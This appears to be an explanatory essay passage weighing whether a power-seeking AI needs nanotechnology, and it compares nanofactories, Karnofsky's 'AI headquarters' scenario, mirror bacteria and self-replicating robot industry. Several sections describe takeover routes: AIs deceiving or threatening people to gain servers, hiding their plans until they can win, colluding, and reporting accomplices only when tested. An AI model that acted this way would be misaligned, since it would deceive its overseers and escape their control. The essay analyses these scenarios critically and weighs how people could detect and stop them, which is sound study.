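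Evolution also had more than three billion years of trials in real chemistry across a whole planet. titotal thought a sensible designer in a hurry would adapt what evolution had produced instead of starting again with new materials. Yudkowsky's first stage does this, since it consists of proteins. But titotal doubted that protein machines would make the second stage easier, because they would not stop two reactive tools from sticking together. A floppy protein arm might also hold those tools less steadily than a microscope does.

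### Calculating instead of testing

Yudkowsky once wrote that a superintelligence watching the world through a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis. Even if this is true, chemistry is a different problem, because physicists have known its basic equations since the 1920s. An AI would need to calculate what those equations imply for particular molecules rather than discover new laws.

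Exact calculations soon become impossible as molecules grow. Electrons in a molecule occupy regions called orbitals. Each orbital can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold two of opposite spin, so n orbitals allow up to 4^n arrangements, which is more than 10^30 for fifty orbitals. Chemists therefore use approximations. When the number of atoms doubles, the most common approximation, density functional theory, takes roughly eight times as long, and coupled cluster, a more accurate standard method, takes about 128 times as long.

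At the first of those rates, simulating all 204 million atoms of Freitas and Merkle's assembler would take nearly 10^16 times as long as simulating a thousand atoms. Only the few hundred atoms around a reaction need the full simulation, though, and a simpler model can handle the rest. But a designer has to check every reaction and every plausible way it could go wrong. Freitas and Merkle's set of nine tools required hundreds of such checks. The usual errors in these calculations can change a predicted failure rate by a large factor.

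Machine learning can make some of these calculations much faster. But a program trained on approximate results tends to reproduce their errors, so it also needs more accurate calculations or measurements to learn from. titotal expected machine learning to speed up research somewhat but not to replace experiments, and noted that a high-quality simulation could take days or weeks even on a supercomputer.

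Engineers can build reliable plumbing without calculating the path of every swirl in the water. An AI could likewise design a nanomachine without predicting every possible reaction, by using only those with wide margins between the right and wrong outcomes. If the wrong outcome needs 2 electronvolts more energy than the right one, an error of 0.2 electronvolts in the calculation hardly matters. This is probably the most promising way to design with few trials. It works only if enough such reactions exist to build a whole machine, including the tools that make its tools, and nobody knows whether they do.

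### How many trials?

Experiments take time even when an AI directs them, because people have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why the last attempt failed. titotal argued that an AI trying to work in secret would either have to rely on people in a laboratory and go at their pace, or first get people to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take years. titotal thought people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if they looked for it. A hundred rounds of work with vacuum chambers and probe microscopes would be harder to explain than one order for proteins, which might go unnoticed.

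The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied under the article that the pace of human science was irrelevant. He asked whether a million superintelligences could succeed within a few years if they had an obedient nation of people to do the physical work, and he didn't assume secrecy. He guessed a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only about 5 per cent that it would be made of diamondoid. titotal put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle at 0 to 10 per cent, but was over 95 per cent confident that some self-replicating machine could be more impressive than bacteria and viruses.

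Kokotajlo argued that nobody knows how much research the task needs, so estimates should range over many factors of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs between ten and ten million times as many experiments as people have done so far, with each factor of ten equally likely. A project that could run 10,000 times as many would have a 50 per cent chance of success. If laboratories limited it to 100 times as many, the chance would be 17 per cent. Extra intelligence makes each experiment more informative, but the chance of success still depends heavily on how many the AI can run. Kokotajlo admitted that his 50 per cent was a guess, and said titotal's figures seemed to be guesses too.

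An AI could also put many trials into a single order. Suppose the first machine needs 20 new proteins and each design has a one in five chance of working, as with RFdiffusion's binding proteins. The chance that all 20 work is about one in 100 trillion. If the AI orders 20 versions of each, the chance that the beaker contains at least one working version of every protein rises to 79 per cent. But the beaker would also contain about 320 failed designs, some of which might clump together or jam the rest, and removing them would require the tests that the AI was trying to avoid.

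### If the machines need not be tiny

Yudkowsky preferred nanomachines to a simpler weapon because an AI would need its own manufacturing before it made sense to kill the people who keep its computers running. He gave this reason when a reader of the protein post suggested engineered pandemics. Nanomachines would provide that manufacturing, but so would any industry that could maintain and copy itself without people.

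*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum post whose author claims little knowledge of physics, argues that there are so many possible nanomachine designs that ruling them all out would require showing that existing life is close to optimal. Even if it is, the post continues, humans show that biological machines can build large artificial ones. DNA can store about 215 million gigabytes per gram, enough for the plans of a power station or a chip factory, so an AI might design a species that builds such things by instinct. If that is also impossible, the post argues, ordinary robot factories could still copy themselves.

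The first step shifts the burden of proof too far, because the lack of a proof that something is impossible doesn't show that anyone could design it quickly. The second has the same weakness as Freitas and Merkle's comparison of memory, since storing a plan is much easier than working it out. The third is the most convincing because human industry as a whole already reproduces itself, but this step gives up much of the speed and secrecy that made nanotechnology so alarming.

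How much speed it gives up depends on closure, the share of their own equipment that factories can make. The post cites an estimate by Carl Feynman that robot factories could double every five weeks, which would multiply them about 2.5 billion times in three years. A commenter guessed that a machine shop would need about five years to copy most of its own equipment, even with electronics, some hard steels and perhaps bearings supplied from outside. At that rate, capacity would grow by only about 50 per cent in three years. Another commenter observed that people would notice such factories, so an AI that needed them would have good reason to appear helpful until they could run without human workers. A third thought that the first superintelligences, running on existing chips, might be unable to design nanomachines or new organisms until they had spent years building more hardware.

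### Evidence that could decide the question

The most useful evidence would be how often AI designs work at the first attempt. AI has greatly reduced the number of designs that must be tested to find one protein that binds to a target. A similar reduction for proteins that move, grip and react in sequence would make Yudkowsky's first stage much more plausible. If a machine needs 20 parts, a 90 per cent success rate for each gives a 12 per cent chance that all of them work, while 99 per cent gives 82 per cent. By 2026 nobody had built a whole machine, so there was no success rate for one.

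The second stage needs a different test, because success with proteins in water may not carry over to stiff materials. AlphaFold 2 showed its accuracy in a contest in which teams predicted the shapes of proteins that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Researchers could test mechanosynthesis in the same way, by having an AI predict what happens when a tool touches a surface, including how often the reaction fails, before a laboratory runs the reaction. Reliable predictions for reactions unlike any in the AI's training data would be strong evidence that it could design with few experiments, while frequent errors would suggest that even a very capable designer would need a laboratory and a good deal of time.

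## Arguments for AI risk that do without nanotechnology, 2013 to 2026

In Yudkowsky's scenarios, molecular machines kill people and replace human industry before anyone notices them. If such machines are impossible or would take decades to develop, an AI that tried to take power would need other ways to do each of these things. Writers since 2013 have suggested several, including disease and robot factories. A disease could kill people quickly but could not make computer chips. Robot factories could do that, but they would take years to multiply, and people could watch them do it.

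### Several hundred million ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without nanotechnology or even superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he assumed a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, then estimated how many copies of it there would be.

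Developers need far more computing to train an AI system than to run it. Karnofsky supposed that training would take 10^30 operations and that each copy would need 10^14 operations a second, which is within the range that Freitas and Merkle had given for a human-equivalent mind. The computers that trained the system could then run copies for a total of

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. Their owner could therefore run 300 million copies for a year each, about 6 per cent as many as the world's five billion people of working age. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run, so that their number might soon reach billions.

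If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be only 30 million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei started from a lower number. He expected the computers of about 2027 to run millions of copies of one model, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million such copies would do the work of 10 to 100 million people, although Amodei noted that they might have to wait for the physical world to respond.

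AIs have no bodies, however many copies are running, and people could switch off their computers. Karnofsky argued that the AIs would look for property where nobody could shut them down, which he called an "AI headquarters". They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting buildings and servers, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. From there they could develop weapons, direct robots to build military equipment and break into computers around the world. He expected them to behave well until they had a real chance of winning, just as most people behave well before a revolution.

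This plan depends on cooperation between AIs rather than on unproven chemistry. Karnofsky took that cooperation as a premise, supposing that "for some weird reason" people kept building systems that joined forces against them. Yudkowsky's scenario needs only one AI that is very good at designing molecules, whereas Karnofsky's needs millions of AIs to keep a conspiracy secret, perhaps for years, while they work among the people they are plotting against. This might be easy for copies of one model, because they would share goals. But if developers caught one copy, they would have reason to suspect all the others.

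### Bacteria in the mirror

Nobody knows how to build grey goo, but bacteria already copy themselves from materials in their surroundings. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating a kind of bacterium that does not yet exist.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and most of life's important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Several scientists had once hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the risks for a 299-page technical report.

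Immune systems recognise germs by the shapes of their molecules, so those of people, animals and plants might not respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria might not attack it either, and most antibiotics would have little effect. Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) quotes the scientists as saying they could not rule out a mirror bacterium that spread "as an invasive species across many ecosystems" and caused lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

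A mirror bacterium would resemble the artificial bacteria that Drexler feared natural life could not resist. Its designers could work from the plan of a natural cell, while an assembler has no such model. But the bacterium would be a much less capable replicator than grey goo. It could use fewer kinds of nutrients than its natural relatives, and it would probably grow no faster than they do. It would do damage by infecting organisms instead of consuming the biosphere, so the heat that Freitas calculated for grey goo would not slow it down or reveal it.

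Much of the warning about mirror bacteria is extrapolation, and nobody could confirm the worst parts without creating one. In 2024 the scientists thought nobody would be able to do so for at least a decade. Since then, chemists have become better at making large mirror-image proteins. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota used non-living chemicals to assemble a synthetic cell that copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, and The Straits Times article does not count it as alive. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that an AI more capable than any existing one could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

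Institutions have responded much faster to mirror life than they did to replicators. In March 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a global moratorium. In July the United States barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to treat countermeasures as a limited fallback. No binding worldwide ban exists, and restrictions on public funding leave out much privately funded work.

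The proposed moratorium resembles the relinquishment Joy wanted in 2000 and invites the same objection, that a ban restrains only people who obey it. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* replied that people who want a catastrophe could not make mirror organisms unless legitimate research had first prepared the way. If this is right, a ban that begins early enough can work. It also gives up little, because the useful products are mirror-image molecules, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, not living mirror cells. Scientists still disagree about how early in the research to stop. An AI that could do the preparatory research by itself would remove the main reason for thinking a ban would work.

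A mirror bacterium could replace grey goo as the weapon in the argument about AI, but it could not replace the nanofactory as a source of supplies. An AI that still relied on people would therefore have a strong reason not to release it.

### Robots that build robots

To do without people, an AI would need an industry that maintains and copies itself, as NASA's team had wanted the lunar factory to do. Two studies published twelve years apart describe how such an industry could start without molecular manufacturing.

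Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, calculated in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) how a civilisation could send replicating probes to other galaxies. To power the launches, it would dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. They assumed that the work would start with one square kilometre of collectors and that each batch of rock would take five years to turn into more. Sunlight is strong near Mercury and the collectors would be thin, so in that time each square kilometre could provide enough energy to lift the rock for several hundred more. Dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the rock leaving in the last four.

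Replicators therefore don't have to be microscopic, or copy themselves within minutes, to transform a solar system in less than a lifetime. Yudkowsky's claim that an AI could use matter throughout the solar system could be true even if molecular manufacturing is impossible. But the calculation starts with automated industry already working on another planet, and doesn't cover how an AI would get that far while people could still stop it.

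Forethought's 2025 study concerns industry on Earth. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide this industry's growth into three phases. AI systems first direct human workers, then robots and factories build more robots and factories, and finally atomically precise manufacturing takes over. According to *The industrial explosion*, robot factories using existing physical technology could double about once a year, and nanotechnology might eventually shorten the doubling time to days or weeks.

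In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, a physicist explains how he reached a similar figure from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. If labour costs nothing, the rate of growth depends on how long machines take to produce their own value in new machines. When $100 worth of machinery makes another $100 worth in a year, the stock doubles every year. He estimated roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. But the tables describe industries that people run, so the estimate assumes that robots could take over every job, including those that depend on skills nobody has written down, which Hanson considered a large part of manufacturing.

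If this industry started with a million robots, it would have 1.02 billion after ten doublings and 8.2 billion after thirteen, about one for every person alive.

| Time for one doubling | A billion robots after | One robot per person after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50 years | 65 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 13 years |
| 5 weeks | 50 weeks | 15 months |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 3 months |

The five-year and five-week rows use the estimates for machine shops and robot factories from the forum discussion of Drexler's ideas. Growth could also speed up as robots improve the factories. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, all thirteen doublings take 4.7 years, and the last takes 25 days.

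All these figures assume full closure. If the robots' chips come from separate plants whose output grows by 30 per cent a year, the number of robots can't grow faster than that. After ten years there would be about 14 million robots instead of a billion. Chip plants are among the most complicated factories in the world, so chips may be the last part that the robots can make for themselves.

In Forethought's account, nanotechnology is the product of an industry that is already enormous, whereas in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario it came before the industry. If molecular manufacturing were impossible, the growth Forethought describes would still happen, though it would stop accelerating at some point.

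A reader of *The industrial explosion* suggested, as an intermediate step, breeding small creatures very quickly and merging them into large "biorobots" that would build factories. A fruit fly population can double its total weight every one to three days, and insects rebuild their bodies when they change from larva to adult. At two days per doubling, a kilogram of creatures would become a million tons in sixty days if they had enough food. But the food supply would soon limit their growth, and nobody knows how to design an animal that builds factories.

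### Borrowing human industry

Yudkowsky also came to rely less on an early nanofactory. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. The book's online supplement answers the question *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* According to the answer, an AI could "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had developed a more advanced way to rearrange matter. It could run on existing computers, take control of existing machines, use existing robots to build better robot factories, and have existing laboratories make its biotechnology, until it no longer needed people.

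The "more advanced" way to rearrange matter may well be molecular manufacturing, so the supplement still allows for it, but the argument no longer requires it to arrive within a week, or before anything else. This protects the argument from most of the objections about tools, surfaces and side reactions, since an AI with its own laboratories and years to work could work through those problems by experiment. However, the AI would have to deceive or control its human suppliers throughout those years.

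The supplement also argues that humans began naked on the savannah and built an industrial civilisation, so a superintelligence that starts from modern industry should find the task easier. The comparison leaves out how long humans took and that no older civilisation opposed them, whereas people could watch a superintelligence and cut off its electricity. The supplement is closer to Karnofsky when it discusses the number of AI copies. It estimates that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, were running at any moment that month, though it puts little weight on comparing copies with people.

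### What people feared in 2026

In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published in Noahpinion in February 2026, the economist Noah Smith wrote that he had become more worried about AI, but not about robots. He argued that an AI would have to control mining, refining, and the production of chips, data centres and robots before it could safely do without humanity. He thought AI would need people to act for it in the physical world for years to come. He quoted Yudkowsky's scenario of mail-order proteins and wrote that a "doomsday virus would be easier to make".

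One of Smith's newer worries was famine. Software runs nearly all farm machinery in rich countries, and he expected AI to write almost all of that software soon. An AI could then stop the machines, and people would begin to starve within weeks. There might be too few programmers left to repair the damage. As evidence that programmers were losing their skills, he cited an experiment by Anthropic in which those who had used AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about the code they had just written. The experiment shows that they learned less in one session, which is far from showing that nobody will be able to repair farm machinery. Smith ranked this danger below others because no company has a monopoly on AI and people could ask a different AI for help.

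Smith put at the top of his list a terrorist who gets an AI to design many lethal viruses and then take control of automated laboratories to make them. In the version that Asia Times republished, he cites a 2025 test on problems in virology laboratories, in which specialists averaged 22 per cent and the best AI model scored 44 per cent. Answering such questions is easier than making a virus that works, and Smith said he was no expert in biology. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* reports that Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses by computer, disputed Smith's scenario.

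In this scenario a person wants to kill, and the AI supplies only the skill. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* treats such misuse separately from loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals. An engineered disease fully replaces nanotechnology in arguments about misuse, because a terrorist who wants everyone dead doesn't need industry afterwards. It only partly replaces nanotechnology in arguments about an AI that takes power, since that AI would still need industry.

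The Hindustan Times article was one of several that appeared after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, listed nuclear war, biological weapons, runaway AI and a takeover of the internet. Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* had five scenarios: something we can't foresee, Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips, biological weapons, nuclear war, and AI damaging society so badly that it collapses. Nanotechnology is on neither list, although eighteen years earlier Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents had rated it as likely as AI to cause extinction. The paperclip machine would still need a way to turn all matter into paperclips, which neither article explains.

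Nuclear war would be the fastest of these disasters and would use weapons that already exist. But researchers at the RAND Corporation concluded in 2025 that safeguards in the command systems then prevented AI from causing a launch. They said this could change if governments gave AI a part in nuclear decisions or if an AI broke into those systems. A nuclear war would also destroy much of the electricity supply and industry that an AI runs on. A takeover of the internet would be less destructive. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within months, causing perhaps billions of dollars of damage. Some experts thought this far-fetched because the internet is so divided. An AI seeking power could use a takeover to get computers and money, but it would still need people to keep the computers running.

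### Slower and easier to see

Critics reply that these routes leave people time to defend themselves. Information Age's article argues that intelligence is not the same as power. A company that wanted to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission, and would then face lawsuits and protests, as builders of data centres already do. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, adds that people threatened by one powerful AI could use others of similar ability to fight back.

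Karnofsky and Forethought's researchers answer that people might see the growth and not want to stop it. Karnofsky expected people to build most of the infrastructure themselves, because AI and robots would be profitable. In that case the permits would go to ordinary companies with commercial reasons for wanting them. The physicist Forethought interviewed argued that competition makes restraint unstable, since any country that held back its factories would fall behind those that didn't. If a country with a fifth of the world's industry doubled it every year while industry elsewhere grew by 3 per cent a year, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in just over two years.

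That example also shows that a slow route gives people time to respond. If the other countries wait a year and then start doubling too, the leader has 40 units of industry to their 82, and stays at just under half their total. With annual doubling, a year's delay lets the leader gain only a factor of two on them, whereas with Drexler's fastest replicators a single day's delay would have been decisive.

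Using one AI against another is a reasonable defence if the systems have different goals. Karnofsky replied that a balance of power between companies or countries doesn't help if their AIs side with each other. He also expected some warning signs, but pointed out that revolutions can move from quiet to fighting very quickly. Whether the defence works depends on whether an AI that discovers another one misbehaving reports it, not on how many AI systems there are. Developers can test this, although an AI that recognised the test might report its accomplice only during the test.

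Disease is the main exception to the claim that the alternatives are slow. Information Age's article reassures readers that viruses which spread easily are usually less deadly, but this rule is loose. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still spread for centuries. Even so, a disease that killed nearly everyone would leave an AI without suppliers unless robots could already do their work. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have to wait for a self-sufficient industry, which would be slow and visible to build. People can measure how close that industry is by checking whether robots can repair a power station, run a mine and build a chip plant without human help. By Smith's account in 2026, robots were still years from doing so.
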